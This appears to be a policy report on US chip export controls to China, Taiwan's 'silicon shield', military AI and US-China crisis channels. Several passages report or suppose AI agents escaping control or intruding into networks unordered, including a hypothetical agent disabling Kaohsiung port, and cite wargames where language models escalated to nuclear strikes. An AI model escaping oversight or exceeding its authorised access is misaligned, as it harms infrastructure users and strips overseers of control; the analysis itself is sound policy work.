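The current controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making such chips. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD had received notices limiting their exports that August. Nvidia then sold China modified chips that stayed under one of the limits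 by exchanging data with one another more slowly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq, it replaced the connection-speed test with a test of performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its area. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

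In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Holland & Knight (2024). The Biden administration issued two more rules in January 2025, its last month in office. One gave foundries and packaging companies new procedures for checking their customers. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to most of the world, with exemptions for certain allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

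### The H200 licences

Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, but it can still train and run advanced models. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

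The licences capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that went to American customers, and barred the use of foundry capacity those customers needed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which incurred a 25% tariff on entering the country.

BIS approved many more chips than China received. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that records from a House committee list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". Beijing caused much of the shortfall. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was admitting the chips case by case and requiring companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

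Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

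### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, instead of importing them. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) from overseas data centers and another 7% from smuggled chips.

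On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule aimed at such rentals, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The measure for a single chip is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

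Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Based on the 750-chip figure, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about 800 times the computing power a Chinese company could rent without triggering the rule.

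The rule covers access through intermediaries and counts linked data centers together. It can also apply to chips already in place. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs authorisation if it later starts providing this much compute to a restricted company. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data center refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

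Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although most American companies operating there are exempt. Other provisions limit foundries and packaging companies to shipping chips from certain designers. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rules are not a complete ban, and how much compute China loses will depend on how strict BIS is.

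Beijing objected immediately. The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion.

A week later, however, China extended the suspension of its 2024 mineral ban to 27 January 2027. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, but retained "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

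### The silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters an attack on the island. China might hold back because its own factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and other products, and a war would stop the supply. The need for these chips might also make the United States more willing to defend Taiwan, which would make an attack riskier for Beijing.

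The Stimson Center expects closer cooperation with Taiwan on AI to give Washington a stronger interest in the island's security. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. But the Stimson Center also reports that Washington's pressure to move production to the United States has reduced Taiwanese trust in the country. Many Taiwanese fear that Americans will care less about the island once they can make the chips at home.

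It is hard to know how much the chip industry protects Taiwan, because nobody can observe a war that it prevented. China refrained from invading for decades before AI companies needed TSMC. Fear of losing the fabs could also make Washington more cautious and lead it to press Taipei to compromise with Beijing. A Chinese leader who considered unification worth a war with the United States would probably not be deterred by a chip shortage.

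### The argument that controls make Taiwan a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think that export controls could reverse the shield's effect. If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when their production stops, while the United States would lose the supply its AI lead depends on. If Chinese leaders feared that this lead was about to become permanent, they might attack while a halt in production could still slow American AI development.

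The article makes a more cautious claim than its title suggests. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect political considerations to remain the main influence on Beijing's Taiwan policy, with AI as an additional incentive.

#### How much a lead in AI is worth

Chinese leaders would think slowing American AI justified a war only if they believed falling behind would be disastrous. Some Americans talk about AI in those terms. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when the article appeared, said neither country could risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. There is less evidence that Xi agrees. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether he expects AI to match human abilities soon, and note that China seems to be focusing on practical uses such as robotics.

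The delays over H200 imports suggest that Beijing is planning for a long competition. If it believed the next two or three years would determine the balance of power, it would have a strong reason to let the chips in, even if that hurt Chinese chipmakers. Its view could still change after an American breakthrough. American officials who describe the race as a matter of survival may make such a change more likely, because Chinese leaders listen to them.

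#### How far American AI relies on Taiwan

American dependence on Taiwan is the best-supported part of the argument. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say only TSMC makes them at the scale and precision frontier AI requires. If TSMC's fabs in Taiwan stopped production, American developers would keep the chips they already had but receive few new ones.

If China seized Taiwan's fabs, it probably could not keep them running. The machines need parts and maintenance from foreign suppliers, which would have strong reasons to stop providing them, and many of the engineers might leave or refuse to cooperate. Beijing could expect to deny chips to the United States, but not to take over the supply.

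Moving production to Arizona should eventually reduce any benefit from attacking the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that Beijing might think it was losing its chance in the years before then. But if about 70% of capacity for the newest chips remains outside the United States in 2030, that chance is disappearing slowly, and the move alone would give Beijing little reason to rush into a war.

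#### What China still receives

China has not been completely cut off from Taiwanese production. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, as well as less advanced chips that the controls do not cover. Some restricted chips also reach China illegally. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to House members that the company's chips had reached China in breach of American rules, according to The Straits Times' *'We love you, Jensen'*.

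Together, the Institute for Progress estimates suggest that China would have relied on rented and smuggled chips for almost two fifths of its advanced compute by the end of 2027. It could lose most of this compute in a war, because foreign data centers would close its accounts and new chips would stop arriving. If BIS enforces the November rule strictly, China will have less of this compute to lose. That would help preserve the American lead but also make the loss of Taiwan's fabs less damaging to Beijing.

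#### Who would lose more

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would lose far more AI chips than China would, but chips would be only a small part of the damage. China could lose export markets and imported fuel, and a conflict with the United States could become nuclear. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick cite China's weak economy and its military's limited combat experience and recent corruption scandals as reasons for Xi to wait.

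Beijing can also hurt the American chip industry by restricting exports of critical minerals, which is far less risky than a blockade or an invasion. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its mineral restrictions helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that this leverage may diminish over time.

There is no public sign that the controls have brought an attack closer, and they had been in force for four years when American officials judged an early invasion to be less likely. AI might matter more in a crisis that began for other reasons. Chinese commanders would then have to decide whether to spare the fabs and whether to let them keep exporting chips. One reason to stop the exports would be to deny those chips to the United States.

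### A worked example

How much an attack would reduce the American lead depends on how many chips each country already has and how many it can add afterwards. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose the United States has 20 units of compute and adds 10 a year, while China has 4 and adds 2. Without a war, they would have 70 and 14 after five years, so the American lead would remain 5 to 1. Now suppose that losing Taiwan removes nine tenths of American additions and one fifth of Chinese ones. The United States then adds 1 unit a year and China adds 1.6:

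United States: 20 + (5 × 1) = 25

China: 4 + (5 × 1.6) = 12

The US lead shrinks to about 2 to 1. At these rates, China would need 27 years to catch up, because the United States starts with so many more chips.

Chips don't last that long, however. Some fail, and others become too slow to be worth the electricity. If each country loses a fifth of its stock every year, then

next year's stock = 0.8 × this year's stock + new chips.

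After five years the United States has 9.9 units and China has 6.7. China overtakes the United States in the ninth year. Wear hurts the United States more because its lead is mostly old chips that it can no longer replace.

| Assumption, over five years | US stock | Chinese stock | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 70 | 14 | US, 5 to 1 |
| Loss of Taiwan, no wear | 25 | 12 | US, 2.1 to 1 |
| Loss of Taiwan, a fifth of chips wear out each year | 9.9 | 6.7 | US, 1.5 to 1 |
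| Loss of Taiwan, no wear, Chinese additions grow by half each year | 25 | 25.1 | About equal |
| Loss of Taiwan, both wear and Chinese growth | 9.9 | 17.9 | China, 1.8 to 1 |
| Loss of Taiwan, no wear, US additions rise by 1 unit each year | 35 | 12 | US, 2.9 to 1 |
| Loss of Taiwan, no wear, China loses two fifths of its additions | 25 | 10 | US, 2.5 to 1 |

The result depends most on how fast Chinese production grows. If China's annual additions started at 1.6 units after an attack and rose by half each year, China would catch up with America within five years. If they started at 2 units in peacetime and grew at the same rate, China would have 30.4 units after five years and America would have 70. That would reduce America's lead from 5 to 1 to 2.3 to 1 without a war. Fast growth in Chinese chipmaking would therefore make an attack on Taiwan's fabs more effective but also less necessary.

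A Chinese leader who expected domestic chip production to stay slow would have more reason to fear a lasting American lead. But an attack would then leave China behind for years unless existing chips wore out quickly. An attack looks most useful if domestic production can grow quickly and Beijing believes the next few years will be decisive.

Compute is only one part of AI progress. Better algorithms could let either country do more with the same chips, and a war could damage data centers and power grids in both countries.

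### What the chip dispute means for AI talks

Bessent described the AI dialogue in his speech of 10 November. Six days later BIS released the rule on rented compute, which his own department and the National Security Council had directed. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Bessent had pushed the rule through. Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether the Americans want to make AI safer or to keep China behind. They may want both, since Bessent can consider Chinese access to chips dangerous and still want a warning when a Chinese AI agent escapes.

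Washington treats its chip export controls as a national security issue, which makes them hard to trade away. Trump relaxed them for the H200, but The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* reports that he said on 29 November he did not want China to have the more advanced Blackwell chips. Members of Congress are considering tighter controls. If Beijing demands relief on chips in exchange for cooperation on AI safety, Trump may be unable to offer much.

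The incident channel could work with chips left off the agenda, because the two governments can agree on how to report a runaway AI agent without agreeing on who may buy an H200 chip. Beijing has already shown some willingness to separate the subjects, since the November rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting.

Chips would be harder to leave out of an agreement to limit AI development. Governments might verify such a limit partly by tracking chips, since compute is one of the easier things to count. But Congress is considering tracking requirements to catch smugglers, so Beijing would have reason to suspect that any tracking system was really meant to enforce export controls. China's efforts to replace American chips would also reduce the number of chips such a system could cover.

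It might help if Washington gave Beijing more notice before major changes to the rules. Beijing would still dislike the controls, but it would have less reason to think that Washington was using the talks to hide its plans. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, soon after the Miami summit. The suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January, and the 90-day period for data centers ends in mid-February. If the presidents leave these matters unsettled, officials may have to build the incident channel during another round of retaliation over chips.

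## Military AI and communication in a Taiwan crisis

The incident channel would matter most in a military crisis over Taiwan, when each side would have little time to tell an accident from an attack. American, Chinese and Taiwanese forces already use some AI and plan to use much more. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained what that requires. American and Chinese officers have met several times since September, but Beijing did not answer American calls in earlier crises.

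### What the armed forces already use

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It puts images from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map and marks objects that may be targets. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that target-finding software of this kind had helped with more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked its suggestions.

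The United States also wants large numbers of drones for a war over Taiwan. In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it delivered only hundreds in that time. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion for a month. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Timothy Frudd reported for The Epoch Times.

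The PLA publishes less about its systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, as saying that the PLA has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's Joint Operations College described an AI "commander" that replaced senior officers in simulated battles, but they had used it only in the laboratory. The PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though this is weak evidence of how much such machines can do on their own.

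Taiwan hopes drones will help it resist a much larger force. In 2025 it received its first American Altius loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. Its main weapons institute also signed an agreement with Auterion, whose software helps drones keep flying when an enemy jams their radio links.

Li (2022), in *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait*, warned of the "first AI war in history", in which autonomous weapons fight each other and a limited conflict escalates out of control. Li thought neither country was ready for such a war. Armies have since used AI to choose targets and guide drones in Ukraine and the Middle East, but no two countries have yet fought a war in which machines made most of the decisions.

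### How AI could make a crisis worse

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a ballistic missile can cross it in minutes. Software that cut the time needed to sort radar and satellite data from ten minutes to one could give a commander nine more minutes to think or to telephone somebody. But a commander who believes that the enemy has the same software may use those minutes to prepare to fire first. If Liao is right that the PLA wants AI so that it can act faster than its opponents, this is a serious possibility.

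#### Errors in unfamiliar conditions

AI systems often fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental missile-recognition program that had been trained on images taken at one angle. When testers gave it images from a different sensor at a steeper angle, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. No developer has data from a modern naval war in the strait, so a commander might discover a similar weakness only after fighting had begun.

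Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a system watches 1,000 ships, five of which are about to attack, and that it recognises 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ships. It would raise about 25 alarms, of which five would be real. In a crisis, captains may switch off their tracking signals, fishing boats may crowd together and both sides may jam radar. If this raises the share of harmless ships wrongly flagged to 10%, the system would raise about 104 alarms, of which still only five would be real.

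#### Reliance on machine advice

The people who are supposed to catch such errors may not have the time or confidence to overrule the machine. Liao worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the Tornado for an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

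Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were civilians with nothing at stake, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could leave officers too trusting of AI.

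People do not always rely on machines. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the error. An officer looking at a ranked list of targets might have neither the minutes Petrov had to think nor a reason of his own to doubt the system.

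#### Drones and cyberattacks

A ship's crew can usually radio an approaching pilot to ask what he is doing. If a drone turns towards the ship, the crew can't tell whether it is following an order, returning home after losing its radio link, or malfunctioning. In September 2022 Taiwanese soldiers shot down a civilian drone over an islet near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands just off the Chinese coast, without knowing who had sent it. In December 2016 a Chinese navy vessel seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later.

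Drones can also make a crisis easier to contain, because shooting one down kills nobody. When Iran destroyed a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing people would have been disproportionate. Surveillance by drone may therefore be safer than surveillance by crewed plane. An armed drone is more dangerous, because the other side has to guess, before it gets close, whether it is going to attack.

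Cyber operations are even harder to interpret. American agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had entered networks that run American power, water and transport systems, probably to disrupt them in a crisis. Beijing denies involvement. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials made remarks that the Americans took as a tacit admission and a warning over Taiwan. A private company's AI agents can now also break into networks without anyone ordering them to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Investigators must then determine whether anyone intended the attack, as well as who carried it out.

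### What wargames and experiments have found

Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Several research groups have tried to develop such scenarios.

RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas in a future where autonomous systems were common. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognising when an opponent is trying to de-escalate. This was a single game, so it can show a possible danger but not how likely it is.

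*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis. Teams of experts and simulated teams of language models chose from a set of responses to the same scenario. The two groups agreed on much of the overall approach but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also depended on which model was used and whether it first simulated a discussion among team members.

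*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, describes a wargame with no human players. In each run, a single language model controlled eight imaginary countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

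Those models are several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer, leading models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and credibility, but their greater ability did not make them more cautious.

The experiments are more relevant to staff officers who ask a model for options than to direct command by a chatbot, which no government is known to allow. If the model's suggestions lean towards force, or change with small differences in wording, a commander could end up in a worse position even after personally approving every decision. A model that launches imaginary missiles may, however, be imitating the fiction in its training data.

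### What the leaders have said about human control

Biden and Xi made their joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for developing military AI prudently and responsibly. In The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point, and that the Geneva talks on AI that May had apparently not covered it.

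The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could still have just five minutes to act on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles and its recommended response. The statement also does not limit conventional weapons that might threaten nuclear forces, such as drones that hunt for missile submarines.

Bessent described a broader understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and counted the understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

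VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account carried by Global Times includes Xi's proposal on human control of AI but no agreement on military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Treasury Secretary Bessent. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

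Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might include only operations as large as a blockade or an invasion, which governments are unlikely to leave to a machine anyway. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved...* notes that the governments have not yet decided which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough, or how to monitor compliance.

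For now, the understanding is an American official's account of a conversation, though it may still give negotiators a starting point. A law would bind American forces more firmly. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither, according to Frudd.

### What "human involvement" could mean

A person can be involved in a military decision at several points, and the machine's share of the work varies greatly between them.

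| What a person approves | Example | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| A whole operation | A president orders the navy to break a blockade | Potentially every target and every shot |
| An automatic defense | A captain switches a warship's Aegis system to automatic during a missile attack | Which incoming missiles to shoot at, and when |
| An area and a type of target | An operator launches an Israeli-made Harpy drone to search an area for radars | Which radar to destroy |
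| Each strike | A drone crew fires at a target that software has suggested | Which targets the crew sees first |

The Shenzhen understanding changes almost nothing if a person only has to approve a whole operation. Requiring approval for each strike would force both sides of the strait to change weapons they already own. China bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s, and Taiwan has built a similar weapon, the Chien Hsiang. It would also make American policy stricter, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean a decision about every shot.

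A ship facing 20 missiles at once cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot, and shooting down a missile kills nobody. The two governments could therefore permit automatic defense against missiles but require individual approval for strikes on crewed ships, aircraft or targets on land. Even then, an automatic defense could mistake a plane for a missile, as the Patriot did.

Individual approval can also become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputed the report and said that its analysts checked targets independently. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the person giving approval needs, and outsiders would find it very hard to check either.

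The two countries have some groundwork for such a discussion. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that includes retired generals. According to Li, its subjects include human oversight, proportionality and targets that should be off limits.

### The military channels

Washington and Beijing have several ways to communicate in a crisis, though none of them helps if one side refuses to talk. The presidents can telephone each other, and the two defense ministries have had a direct line since 2008. The officers who command forces near Taiwan can also speak to each other, and naval and air officers meet regularly to discuss safety.

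After the aircraft collision of April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would take his call, even though he was a retired admiral who knew many PLA leaders personally. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined and later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

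The two defense ministries had no direct line in 2001, but they had one in 2023 and Beijing chose not to use it. Chinese officers may need political approval before they speak, and their leaders may want to agree on an account of events first. Beijing also cuts off contact in protest, as when it cancelled military talks in 2022. American officials waiting for a response can't easily tell which of these reasons applies.

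#### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

Military contacts have improved since then. Hegseth met China's defense minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia in October 2025, and they agreed to set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", in Hegseth's words as quoted by The Watch, a military magazine. At annual defense talks that December, the Americans again asked for a wider range of contacts, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*.

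In September 2026, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang leads the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which would direct operations against Taiwan. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes the meeting as resuming command-level talks after a two-year freeze.

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. The two sides discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but announced no specific measures.

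The group has met four times in six years, although the Pentagon calls this meeting annual. In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesman counts it as the fourth, and Defense-Aerospace carries the American release on the first, a video conference in October 2020. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* mistakenly calls the November meeting the group's first.

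The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Beijing announced it after the September summit without explaining how it would work, and the American summaries did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. In mid-November, United Daily News summarised a South China Morning Post report in which three sources said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department seemed to disagree about the memorandum's scope. One source thought Beijing was ready to finish it. By early December, neither side had announced signing it.

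The same report quotes an unnamed Chinese analyst who considers the working group too junior. He said the existing arrangements can handle close encounters between ships or aircraft, but not a crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, reached a similar conclusion in June. Its *US China Report 2026* (2026) calls Taiwan the most dangerous potential source of conflict and the existing crisis mechanisms insufficient, although its experts did not expect a direct confrontation soon.

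Maritime safety talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the presidents' meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. Those rules were written in 2014, largely for crews who can talk to each other by radio. The officers could usefully add drones to the 2027 topics, starting with a common signal for a drone that has lost contact with its operator.

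Published accounts of these military meetings don't mention AI, and economic officials have handled the AI incident channel. In a crisis involving both AI and armed forces, a warning might therefore reach economic officials before military ones.

### A port fails during a blockade exercise

In this hypothetical case, Washington has approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, and Beijing has responded by suspending several dialogues and announcing a week of exercises. PLA ships are rehearsing a blockade outside Kaohsiung, the island's largest port. At eight in the morning on the third day, the port's computers stop working. The cranes can't work because nobody knows which container is which. The cause is an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing to find weaknesses in port software. The agent has escaped onto the internet and reached Kaohsiung's systems.

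#### Who detects it

The port's engineers notice first and suspect criminals. Their suspicion is reasonable, because hackers demanding a ransom stopped the Japanese port of Nagoya for more than two days in July 2023. Within a few hours, investigators find that the intruder used rented servers in Malaysia to try hundreds of ways in, faster than any person could. A PLA unit, a criminal gang with a downloaded AI model, or a company whose test had gone wrong could have left these traces.

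If this is the start of a real blockade, Taiwan's armed forces need to disperse their ships and missile launchers immediately, so they can't wait until they are certain. PLA commanders will see this movement but may know nothing about the port, and could conclude that Taiwan is preparing to attack the forces in the exercise. AI systems on either side that monitor for unusual activity would now detect a lot of it.

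The company in China may be the last to find out. It recognises its agent after six hours, much sooner than OpenAI recognised its own after the Hugging Face attack.

#### Who calls

It is now two in the afternoon in Taiwan and one in the morning in Washington. The company tells a Chinese regulator, who needs to find an official authorized to warn the Americans. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. If the message reaches an AI testing office in Washington, someone there has to forward it to the Pentagon, which then has to send it to Paparo's headquarters in Hawaii.

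Taipei needs the warning most but has no place in the channel and no official dialogue with Beijing, so the message would have to go through Washington. Chinese officials might object even to that, because they consider Kaohsiung a Chinese port, and notifying the United States about an accident there could look like an admission that it has a legitimate interest in Taiwan. The PLA might also prefer to say nothing while its exercise is putting pressure on the island.

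#### What each side can disclose

Beijing could safely share most of what a peacetime warning would contain, including any command that shuts the agent down. But it might withhold details of the software flaw the agent had used, since the PLA might want to use that flaw itself. It might also withhold the company's name if the company worked for the armed forces.

Washington could tell Beijing which systems had failed if Taipei agreed. But Washington would not want to reveal how its intelligence agencies track PLA ships or what they have seen inside Chinese networks. If those sources supported the Chinese account, American officials might believe the warning but be unable to explain why to Taipei or Congress.

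#### Why the warning might not be believed

Many American analysts would suspect the PLA because a port stopped working during a rehearsal for closing ports. They would remember Volt Typhoon and Beijing's denials. They would also see that China could delay an American response for a day by calling a deliberate attack an accident.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the analysts at first think a deliberate attack is four times as likely as an accident. They believe that Beijing would send a warning in 60% of accidents and a false one in 30% of attacks. Because a warning is twice as likely after an accident as after an attack, receiving one halves the odds of an attack from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which is still a probability of about 67%.

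A warning is more convincing when it includes something an attacker would not want to give away, such as a command that shuts down the agent. The analysts expect Beijing to send a working command with its warning in half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, because an attacker would be giving up the weapon. Receiving both is therefore ten times as likely after an accident, and would lower the odds of an attack from 4:1 to 4:10, a probability of about 29%.

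Beijing would have similar doubts if the roles were reversed. If an American company's agent disabled the port of Xiamen, on the Chinese coast opposite Kinmen, during the same exercise, PLA officers might assume the United States was trying to disrupt their operation. The US military openly says it operates in foreign networks to stop threats at their source.

### Keeping the channel open

In the Kaohsiung case, Beijing has suspended dialogues because of an arms sale, so the incident channel would have to keep working just when Chinese leaders had the most reason to close it. It would be more likely to stay open if both sides treated warnings as a routine technical duty.

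Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have each run a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where duty officers exchange standard messages at all hours. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notices the treaty required. It said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries had an interest in not mistaking a test for an attack, and sending the notices required no meeting between politicians.

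An American and a Chinese duty officer could exchange a test message every day. Operators already test the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour. Regular tests would reveal broken equipment, and the staff would learn each other's procedures before a crisis. If the Chinese side stopped replying on the day of an arms sale, Washington would at least find out before it needed to send a real warning.

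Each warning should go to military and civilian officers at the same time, so that Paparo and Yang would not have to wait for another agency to pass it on. The two governments would also need to agree on wording about Taiwan. They could, for instance, say that the channel covers incidents "wherever they occur" and that passing on a warning does not affect either side's position on the island's status. Beijing has accepted practical wording of this kind before. Taiwan takes part in the Olympics and APEC alongside China under the name "Chinese Taipei".

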